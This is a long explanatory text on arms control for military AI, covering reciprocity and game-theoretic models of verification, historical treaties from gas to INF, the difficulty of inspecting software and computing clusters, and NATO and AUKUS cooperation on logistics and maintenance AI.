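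### What earlier limits depended on

Lamberth and Scharre use two conditions, desirability and feasibility, to explain why states have kept some limits on weapons and abandoned others. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, a balance CNAS also uses. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and verify each other's compliance, and how many states must take part. AI poses its own verification problems because access that proves compliance can also reveal military secrets.

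Reciprocity affects both whether states want a limit and whether they keep it. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any one country failed to comply. This in effect wrote permanent retaliation into the treaty. The three countries thereby weakened the ban in law, but they also warned every party that it could not expect to use gas without retaliation. The drawback is that, in a treaty with many parties, a single violator can release all the others from the ban.

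The poison gas rules before the First World War failed partly because they were unclear. They banned only gas released from projectiles. Germany's first large-scale chlorine attack, at the Second Battle of Ypres, was technically legal because its troops released the gas from canisters. Lamberth and Scharre found that complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The Cold War treaties worked despite being complicated, but they had only two parties and limited what each could build in peacetime rather than what it could do in battle.

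The submarine rules failed because obeying them was too dangerous for submarines. The drafters had not foreseen how submarines would fight, and they required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew on board before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both hoped to avoid bombing cities and bombed only military targets, but an accident helped end this restraint. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler held back because he feared retaliation, not because of international law. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. Faster detection would not have preserved the restraint, because Britain knew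 at once that Germany had bombed London but could not tell that the crews had made a mistake.

These are single cases, and a historian could pick others, but James Morrow examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report that he found reciprocity was the key to compliance, and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped by making clear what each side should not do. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy had broken the rules, because their domestic institutions made it harder to change course.

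Morrow's evidence applies to some kinds of military AI better than others. Violations in war usually have victims, who can tell their government what happened. But if a rule forbids armies to let software choose targets, the people under attack may never learn whether software chose them. Morrow also studied how armies behaved during wars, while many proposals for AI would limit what states develop before a war starts.

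### Why AI is a difficult case

No government knows how large T is for most uses of military AI. Armies knew as little about gas in 1914, and Germany tried it hoping it would win the war. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states unsure of a new technology's value tend to keep the option of using it. Many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare, and that expectation can prevent agreement on a limit even where their spending does not match their rhetoric. Hype raises T, and it also makes the technology's failures seem unlikely, which hides a danger that would otherwise lower T.

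Uncertainty can also make a ban easier, if governments agree on one before their armies depend on the weapon. States banned lasers designed to blind people before armies relied on them, and the ban has held so far. Much of that opportunity has gone for targeting software, because American commanders have already fought a war with Maven and would be giving up a tool they know and value. Armies may not yet depend on swarms of autonomous weapons, since they have not fielded them widely.

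A state must also be able to tell that its rival has broken the rule. After a drone strike, investigators may identify the country that launched the drone but not whether a person or an algorithm selected the target. If an intelligence agency needs several incidents to establish a pattern, L rises from one round to several. With T at 5, an L of four rounds raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.84. The victim may also hesitate to retaliate on doubtful evidence, which gives the cheater more time.

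Permanent retaliation best deters deliberate cheating but handles accidental breaches worst, because a single software error would end the agreement. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread the other's move. Cooperation declined, and a single misreading could set off a long series of alternating reprisals. TIT FOR TAT still won, but he concluded that a response slightly smaller than the provocation would often be better, because the reprisals would then die down.

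Mild punishment deters cheating only when the gain from cheating is modest. When T is 5, a cheater gains 2 points over restraint for one round, then loses 2 in each round of punishment. Two rounds of punishment deter any state whose δ is at least 0.62. When T is 21, the cheater gains 18 points, and the punishment must last at least nine rounds even if the state values the future as much as the present. Rivals therefore have the least room to forgive mistakes where the military advantage is greatest. This is a problem for AI because its mistakes can be hard to distinguish from deliberate acts. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have had little reason to believe that a chatbot's error was to blame.

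The number of countries adds to the difficulty. In the Cold War, the two superpowers could settle many questions between themselves and bring others along. AI is a general-purpose technology with a large civilian industry, so many more states could undermine a limit by ignoring it. Lamberth and Scharre think the United States and China could still shape what other countries expect if they moved first. That is more plausible for expensive systems, which few states can build, than for cheap armed drones.

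### Is an arms race inevitable?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, states can hold back without trusting each other. Axelrod argued that the durability of the relationship matters more than trust, since each player complies out of concern for its own future payoffs. Some people conclude that states are bound to race because none can trust its rivals to hold back, but that conclusion assumes the game has only one round.

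His most striking evidence is that soldiers along parts of the Western Front in the First World War avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same, often in defiance of their commanders. The historian Tony Ashworth estimated that this happened in about a third of the periods that British divisions spent in the trenches. The two sides had no treaty, but the same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could retaliate if the other broke the truce, and a single shot gained a soldier very little.

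Governments have shown similar restraint. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War without any formal agreement. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War. States have also agreed in advance not to put nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, and not to build military bases in Antarctica.

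These examples disprove the claim that racing is inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about targeting software. Saw-backed bayonets do not win wars, and few governments had urgent plans for the seabed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and that it remains the exception when states compete. For uses of AI that might decide a war, the better argument against fatalism is that nobody has yet shown that a lead would last or that cheating would be undetectable. Reciprocity would fail if either were true. Otherwise, the outcome depends partly on what each side expects of the other, and a government convinced that a race is unavoidable will start one. The British officers who planned the railway to Seistan considered only three of the four possible outcomes.

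## Why checking compliance exposes military secrets

A state that suspects its rival of cheating could ask to inspect the rival's bases and factories. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch most violations early enough for retaliation to hurt the cheater. But governments usually refuse such access, even when they are complying, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns what else it holds and how an enemy might attack it. This tension between proving compliance and protecting military secrets is called the transparency–security trade-off.

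In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but would also make the United States disclose more of its own secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) cite this estimate in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They think this trade-off, more than the fear of cheating, explains why states so seldom limit their arms, and they built a mathematical model to show when it prevents a deal that would benefit both sides.

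### Closed and open deals

In the model, state B can arm and state A monitors it. In each round, A either makes B an offer on the issues they dispute or takes a costly step such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to try to arm, which costs something and may fail. Everyone sees the new weapons if the attempt succeeds, but A may not find out about a failed attempt.

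Without an agreement, B tries to arm whenever it can, because better weapons would force A to make better offers. A may respond by going to war or building up its own arms. Under a deal, B doesn't arm, and A gives it better terms in return. A "closed" deal relies on what A can learn without B's help, through spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In an "open" deal, B also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over records.

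A closed deal holds only if B cannot expect to gain by arming in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the weight that B gives to the next round, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a round.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning the value that the deal saves for the two states together compared with its collapse. It has nothing to do with the S of the prisoner's dilemma.
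- k is the cost of an attempt.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons.
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating B loses it. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

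An open deal must meet the same condition, with a higher τ because inspectors see more than satellites do, and with values for S and V that reflect what A has learned. It must also meet a second condition. Let M be what A could expect from a conflict that it started while B was open to inspection:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The 1 on the left is the value of the disputed issues in a single round, and 1/(1−δ) is their value over all rounds. A must get at least M from the deal, or it will use what its inspectors have found to attack or arm. B must get at least what it could gain by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If these two minimums add up to more than there is to share, no division can satisfy both states. The second condition therefore limits how much B's openness may help A in a conflict.

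### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The disputed issues are worth 1 a round and δ is 0.95, so their total value is 20. If the two states fight before B has armed, A can expect 12 and B 6. The war destroys the remaining 2, which is the surplus S that a deal would save. New weapons would raise B's expected payoff to 16, so the prize for cheating, W − V, is 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1.

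| Chance that an attempt succeeds in a round (λ) | Prize for cheating (W − V) | Lowest detection chance that deters B (τ) | Highest conflict payoff that access may give A (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.39 | 13.1 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0.64 | 12.6 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.22 | 13.4 |

The detection figures hold the punishment values fixed at 12 for A and 6 for B, although in a real open deal A's access would change them. In the first row, A must catch about two failed attempts in five, and its access must not raise its conflict payoff from 12 to more than 13.1. If B can arm a little faster, as in the second row, A needs to see much more and B can't safely reveal as much.

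The third row is relevant to which military uses of AI states could agree to limit. A rule needs less monitoring when states would gain less by breaking it, so a rule on maintenance software could survive with checks far too weak for a rule on targeting.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. A would see at once that B was arming and respond just as quickly as it would have without a deal, so the agreement would leave it no worse off. This result assumes rounds so short that B cannot get far before A reacts, which reconciles it with the finding that a large temptation weakens reciprocity. With the numbers above, even certain detection no longer deters B once λ passes about 0.21. The assumption of short rounds is much less plausible for a state that can change its weapons overnight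 with new software.

The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that A never receives a false alarm and that only one state can arm. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. The online appendix to their *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that both arm and monitor each other. The main results still hold, and a trade-off that is too severe for either state is enough to prevent an open deal.

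### Iraq, warships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which American intelligence could not supply. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could have settled the matter, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam himself, and Iraq mostly obstructed inspections of places such as that office and his palaces. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that the weapons programmes were continuing and invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended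 them by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones. This may be too generous to Iraq, which planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq also faced an unusually severe trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime, because the state demanding access was plotting to remove its leader.

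Arms negotiations among the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s provide a cleaner comparison, because the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapon. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring their guns. By contrast, a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

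Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and aircraft, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain refused to be inspected in the same way. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered them safe only as long as other countries did not know about the shortage. If inspectors had exposed it, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that inspections would teach Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records of the negotiations for a rival explanation, that governments wanted to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones.

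In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. Moscow refused. American officials privately disliked the idea as well, because inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to better spy satellites. They point out that SALT I limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, and not the missiles themselves. They also acknowledge that the 1964 proposal failed partly because the Soviet Union was behind and a freeze would have kept it there.

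During the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets went from severe to mild. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not reliably track them. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials slowly realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth and radar plants. The plan would also have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory, so the officials nicknamed it after the cereal.

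In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed continuous monitoring at the gates of a single missile plant. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed a scanner for the exit that could tell them apart by the second stage without opening the canister and revealed little else about the permitted missile. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would weaken the country. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The Soviets later complained that the scanner recorded images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

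The scanner was only part of the reason for the change. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds, and he wanted agreements that his predecessors had not. But he could more easily accept inspectors at a factory gate than inspectors who could go anywhere.

### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies force states into a much harsher trade-off than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether engineers develop them separately, where states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

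Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. When the technology is highly integrated, an inspection also reveals more about things the inspectors didn't come to check. For example, a check on armed drones might reveal weaknesses in a country's unarmed drones, or the commercial secrets of the factory that makes them.

| | Low integration | High integration |
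|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles |

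Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five moved from one combination to another over time, making 29 episodes in total. Two episodes fell in the most favourable cell, and both produced agreements. Five fell in the dead zone, where the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no formal verification, and states have notoriously violated it, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

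The six episodes involving technologies that were hard to distinguish but had low integration gave mixed results. Governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials worried in 1967 about Soviet inspectors in their nuclear plants, they feared industrial espionage rather than a wider military risk. The remaining 16 episodes involved technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used. In these cases, states often relied on their own intelligence or let inspectors visit only certain places at certain times.

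Anti-satellite weapons show how the dead zone can prevent an agreement even when both sides have reason to want one. The superpowers knew an arms race in space could make war more likely, and they negotiated three times between 1978 and 1989. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that it was a civilian vehicle but could not work out how to prove this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could pose an unacceptable risk.

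Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I to better satellite monitoring, but Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962, the United States could already find the main Soviet launch sites by satellite, but could not tell a space rocket from a nuclear missile. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos and launched larger, liquid-fuelled space rockets from well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different ways an AI agreement could become more feasible. Monitoring could improve, or military and civilian systems could become easier to distinguish.

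The pattern fits the theory well, but the dead zone contains only five episodes. The researchers also had to judge whether each technology counted as high or low, and they already knew which ones states had managed to limit.

### Where AI belongs

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because the list leaves out those that only improve or support other weapons. But Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that it will fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also expect it to spread so widely that a state would hesitate to show even one algorithm, for fear of what it might reveal about the rest.

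The American armed forces' use of commercial chatbots and Maven supports both expectations. But some military AI is less integrated than Maven, which handles targets, supplies and budgets together. Inspecting a program written for one type of missile, for example, would reveal less about the rest of an army.

Vaynman and Volpe classify drones as being in the dead zone since 2006. Before then, military drones were easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and states agreed to limit them without inspections. Commercial competition then made small drones cheap and common. Large armed drones are still easy to recognise, but a small quadcopter may carry either a farmer's camera or a soldier's grenade.

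Large computing clusters, the halls of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, are harder to classify. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that their buildings, power supply and cooling are visible. But one cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, and an outside observer cannot tell its military work from its civilian work. Inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Records of what the chips had done might also reveal how fast the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis and which sites supported secret work. Clusters therefore fall in the dead zone for rules about what they compute, but are closer to warships for rules about how many exist.

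Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic way out of the dead zone, which is to ban the technology altogether. The powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but the harm to their economies would have been far too great. A ban on all advanced AI would likewise be easier to check than a ban on its military use, but governments would find it just as hard to accept.

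### Why software is hard to inspect

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch and count the missiles as the other side destroyed them. But a trained AI model is a file, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence (2023)*, the proceedings of a workshop, notes that software spreads easily and evades monitoring, which is why efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware. Copying also shortens the time available for a response. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden model only after its owner has copied it, they are too late to prevent the violation.

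Software updates cause a different problem. Inspectors might confirm that a drone asks its operator before it fires, but an update the next day could remove that step from every drone in the fleet without visibly changing the hardware. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, quick updates raise λ, the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before anyone reacts. A then needs to monitor B more closely, while B can safely reveal less.

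Human control is the hardest thing to confirm from outside, because a drone strike looks the same whether an operator or an algorithm chose the target. An inspector in the control room might see an officer approve each strike, but could not tell whether the officer had considered the target or merely accepted the software's suggestion. Armed forces could log these decisions, but the state under inspection would write the logging software and could use it to falsify the records.

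*AI Verification* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says many experts believe that inspectors would need full access to a system's software to determine how far AI controls it. If that access gave a rival a copy of a targeting system's model, the rival could test thousands of camouflage patterns and decoys until it found some that fooled the system, or use the model in its own forces.

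A state could give inspectors full access to its most valuable military software and still fail to prove that it had kept its promise. Arms inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished permitted from banned Soviet missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent. A model consists of billions of numbers, and attempts to predict its behavior from them have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

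### What outsiders can still check

Verification does not have to be perfect. Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, thought it was enough to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. Coe and Vaynman's model also allows for imperfect detection, since the required chance of detection in the worked example was well below 1. In practice, an agreement on AI depends on whether states can find rules that need little access to check, or ways to limit what that access reveals.

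Countries could check compliance with some rules without access to each other's weapons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that outsiders can observe, such as the size, weight or payload of an AI-enabled weapon. A cap on the payload of uncrewed aircraft could work as a closed deal, much as the naval treaties did. It would reduce the damage that a malfunctioning aircraft could do, but it would not show who or what was choosing the targets.

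Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. Two navies could agree, for instance, to keep uncrewed boats a certain distance from each other's warships, and each could check this with its own radar. But a state learns of a violation only after the other side has committed it, which may be tolerable when a boat comes too close but not when the violation is a surprise attack.

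Other rules would need inspectors, but could restrict what they learn. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that states need "demonstrable control" over the information they give away. A host can decide where a human inspector goes, but cannot stop them from looking around or make them forget what they saw. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution is safer if both sides understand how it works. The scanner at the Soviet missile plant came close to this ideal. AI would make a poor inspector by the same standard, because a state could not be sure what a rival's secret algorithms might infer from its data.

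CSET proposes something similar for software. Inspectors would examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that release a weapon, and confirm that no AI could operate them. The rest of the code, including the part that recognises targets, could stay secret. This would work better for a rule that a person must fire the weapon than for a rule that a person must choose the target, because the AI could still recommend every target. Inspectors would also need a way to know that nobody had changed the software after they left.

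A neutral third party could in principle inspect everything and report only whether each side had complied. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep their secrets. Few governments would take that secrecy for granted, because the CIA used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

Secure chips might one day help check compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building them into drones, where they could verify how the drone makes decisions. A government could switch off the verification at any time, so the arrangement would still depend on the other side's ability to respond in kind. No one has shown how a rival could check that the chip was correctly connected to the weapon without learning too much about the weapon.

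Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's internal numbers, but in 2025 it was still very slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a method that took 803 seconds to produce the proof for a single use of a fairly small language model. The methods it reviewed also failed to hide the model's basic design. And a proof that one approved program ran correctly would not show that an army was using no others.

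Several research groups hope to monitor the computing power used to train large models instead of inspecting the weapons themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many agreements on AI development, even at short notice, if they had the political will and the monitored countries cooperated. But it finds that most methods need years of research before anyone can use them, and that it is hard to tell what chips are doing when their owner wants to hide it.

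## Low-impact military uses: logistics, maintenance, medicine and testing

Allies rarely need inspectors to enforce a common rule on spare-parts software, because none of them gains much by secretly breaking it. Getting equipment from different countries to work together is harder. Major General Dominique Luzeaux, NATO's digital transformation champion, wants to be able to pair an American drone with a German command system and a French sensor, according to Defense One's *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says* (2026).

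NATO and its members use a program called DINO SAAR to plan air-to-air refuelling missions and update the plans as conditions change. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the program's plans needed fewer tankers for the same set of missions, which frees aircraft for other work. But the command gives no figures and was assessing its own product.

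Shared repairs offer similar savings. The United States and its Indo-Pacific partners are exploring a repair hub in Japan for F-15 and F-16 engines and another in South Korea for Chinook helicopter engines, according to The Dallas Express' *16 Nations Boost Indo-Pacific Defense*. Such a hub could use software to forecast which parts it will need, but only if every customer numbers its parts and counts its flying hours the same way.

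Finding the mismatches between countries' command systems takes a lot of work. In 2026, more than 4,000 people from 46 countries spent three weeks in Bydgoszcz, Poland, connecting their systems and running more than 30,000 tests, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026). Some systems worked as intended, but others failed in ways that showed up only once they were connected.

This is the same coordination game as with civilian products, including the argument over whose standard to adopt. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026) warns that whoever defines NATO's common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. The American position is strong. NATO's own version of Maven met all its technical requirements in June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational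 Capability* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that allies lacked American resources, experience and scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) points out that allies who learn military AI from the United States will probably come to rely on its suppliers too.

A common standard can also outlast the technology it was written for. NATO's Link 16 network lets a ship and a missile battery share targets that each has already identified, but not the raw radar echoes behind them, which would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. Each system therefore throws away faint echoes that might have revealed an aircraft if the two had combined them.

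### Two air forces and one fuel pump

Suppose two allied air forces fly the same fighter and want a single model to predict when its fuel pumps will fail. Pumps seldom fail, so each air force has few examples, and the model learns more from both sets of records than from either alone. The numbers below are invented.

Two air forces can share a maintenance model only if their data match. Suppose one logs the hours its engines run, while the other logs only the hours its jets fly. Engines also run on the ground, so each flight hour means 1.3 engine hours. A model trained on the first air force's data recommends replacing a pump after 400 hours. If the second air force applies that limit to flight hours, its pumps will run for 520 engine hours, 30% too long. If the units were reversed, it would replace pumps too early. Similar faults occur in real records, even within one country. GAO, the US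 government's auditor, has repeatedly reported inaccurate data in the logistics system for the F-35 fighter.

The two air forces then need the same test. Suppose they try the model on 1,000 pumps, 50 of which are about to fail, and it raises 90 alarms, 45 of them correct. One air force reports that the model catches 90% of failures, and the other that half its alarms are false. Both are correct, but one may approve the model and the other reject it. They must agree on what to measure and on what predicted probability of failure should trigger an alarm. They also need to test the model on both fleets, since one trained on jets at a cold coastal base may miss the wear that desert dust causes.

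Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, listed similar questions about sharing AI-processed intelligence: whose model was used, what data it was trained on, and what assumptions and confidence threshold were applied. He wants a single model for the whole alliance, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026).

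Secrecy is harder to settle, as buyers of the F-35 fighter found. Its original logistics system, ALIS, ordered parts, guided repairs, and sent data to the United States and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Some buyers feared that the data would reveal when and where their jets were flying. At least two threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data, according to Pentagon documents obtained by Defense News (*Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, 2019). The admiral running the programme said he had never heard such a threat.

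Australia reviewed the system's data security in 2013, but the Pentagon did not class the problem as a serious deficiency until December 2016. In August 2018 the Pentagon paid Lockheed $26 million to develop a filter that let each country review and block outgoing data. Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the filter by June 2019. Countries could withhold pilots' names and the location and availability of their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. A country that withheld too much risked extra inspections and late spare parts, because Lockheed used the data to judge when each jet needed work.

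The filter eased the trade-off between transparency and security because a manufacturer can judge the wear on a pump without knowing where the jet has been. It could not remove the trade-off, since the hours on a pump still show how much a country has been flying. Five years passed between the Australian review and a contract to address the problem, even though the countries were close allies and the system was meant to keep their aircraft flying.

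The last issue is liability. Suppose the model misses a failing pump and the second air force loses a jet. The first air force trained the model, the second supplied some of the faulty records, and a contractor maintained the software. If they have not agreed beforehand who pays, each air force has reason to ignore the forecasts and keep inspecting pumps on the old schedule, in which case the model they paid for would save no work.

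### What allies have agreed and tried

The AI strategy that NATO adopted in October 2021 commits the alliance and its members to six principles for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability means that a system has a defined use and is tested for it throughout its life. Governability includes being able to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The strategy says the principles are meant to help allied forces work together, and they apply to every military use of AI, from payroll to targeting. They don't specify how accurate a model must be or who must accept whose test results.

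NATO has been slow to turn them into a standard that companies could be tested against. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board first met in February 2023 to start work on a certification standard due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated in November 2026, records the start of this work but not its completion.

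Testing has moved faster. NATO's innovation agency had 182 affiliated test centres in 28 member countries by March 2024, and a range in Latvia ran its first test campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. A plan that NATO leaders endorsed in June 2025 calls for common "standards of approval" and aims to get new products into service within 24 months. The plan offers members shared objectives and best practices, whereas the 1958 vehicle agreement requires a country to accept another's approval.

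Luzeaux admits that NATO is known for "too many" standards that take too long to implement. Its new policy is to adopt civilian standards unchanged. Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that in October 2026 the alliance also tried using AI to connect incompatible command systems instead of writing more standards. Software like this might convert one air force's flight hours into the other's engine hours, but it cannot determine what an ally is allowed to see. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's military modernisation, said in November that the alliance already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale, according to *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

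AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further in sharing the AI itself. The Australian Department of Defence describes the trials below in a 2023 publication, in *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) and in *Capability achievements*.

| Date | Place | What the three countries did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, Britain | Swapped AI models between their drones and retrained models in flight |
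| Late 2023 | South Australia | Tested whether robotic vehicles could finish missions and stay connected under hostile conditions |
| October 2024 | Jervis Bay, Australia, and the US coast | Controlled each other's uncrewed systems from the opposite side of the Pacific |
| July 2025 | Australia | Ran jointly developed software on an Australian patrol aircraft to find submarines from sonar data |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, Britain | Exchanged drone and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time |

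The department calls the trials successful but publishes no error rates. Critics say this side of AUKUS has moved more slowly than its submarine programme, according to National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). The partners announced their first flagship technology project only in May 2026, almost five years after founding AUKUS. Each country will first build payloads that fit the others' underwater drones, and the partners will then develop joint payloads, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026). They will also set common standards. Deliveries should begin in 2027, for missions ranging from logistics to strikes.

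Little of this is low-impact. Finding submarines is among the most valuable things military AI might do, yet three countries developed software for it together. Allies benefit when one of them gets better at hunting submarines, so they have little private advantage to protect from one another. Private advantage therefore depends on who the other party is as well as on the technology, and cooperation within NATO or AUKUS is weak evidence that rivals could agree on the same uses.

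Looser groups mostly exchange advice. The AI Partnership for Defense began in September 2020 with 13 countries: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden, according to Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles*. By its eleventh meeting, in June 2025, it had grown to 16 defence institutions, according to the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025). Members at that meeting presented examples of how they use AI. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a narrower partnership on AI and autonomy, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

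### What rivals could share

The American and Chinese air forces would gain almost nothing from a common refuelling planner, because Chinese tankers do not refuel American jets. They might even lose by it, because a shared data format makes intercepted messages easier to read. An enemy who saw a forecast of which pumps will fail next month would also learn which aircraft are about to be grounded. Rivals can therefore fail to agree on maintenance software because they would gain so little from an agreement, even if neither is tempted to cheat.

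American law treats even logistics as sensitive. A 1999 act restricts contacts with China's military in 12 areas, including "advanced logistical operations". It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. A critic of the law, writing in China-US Focus, calls this exemption a deliberate backdoor. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014) reports that the Pentagon is concerned that China's forces learn from more advanced ones during joint exercises.

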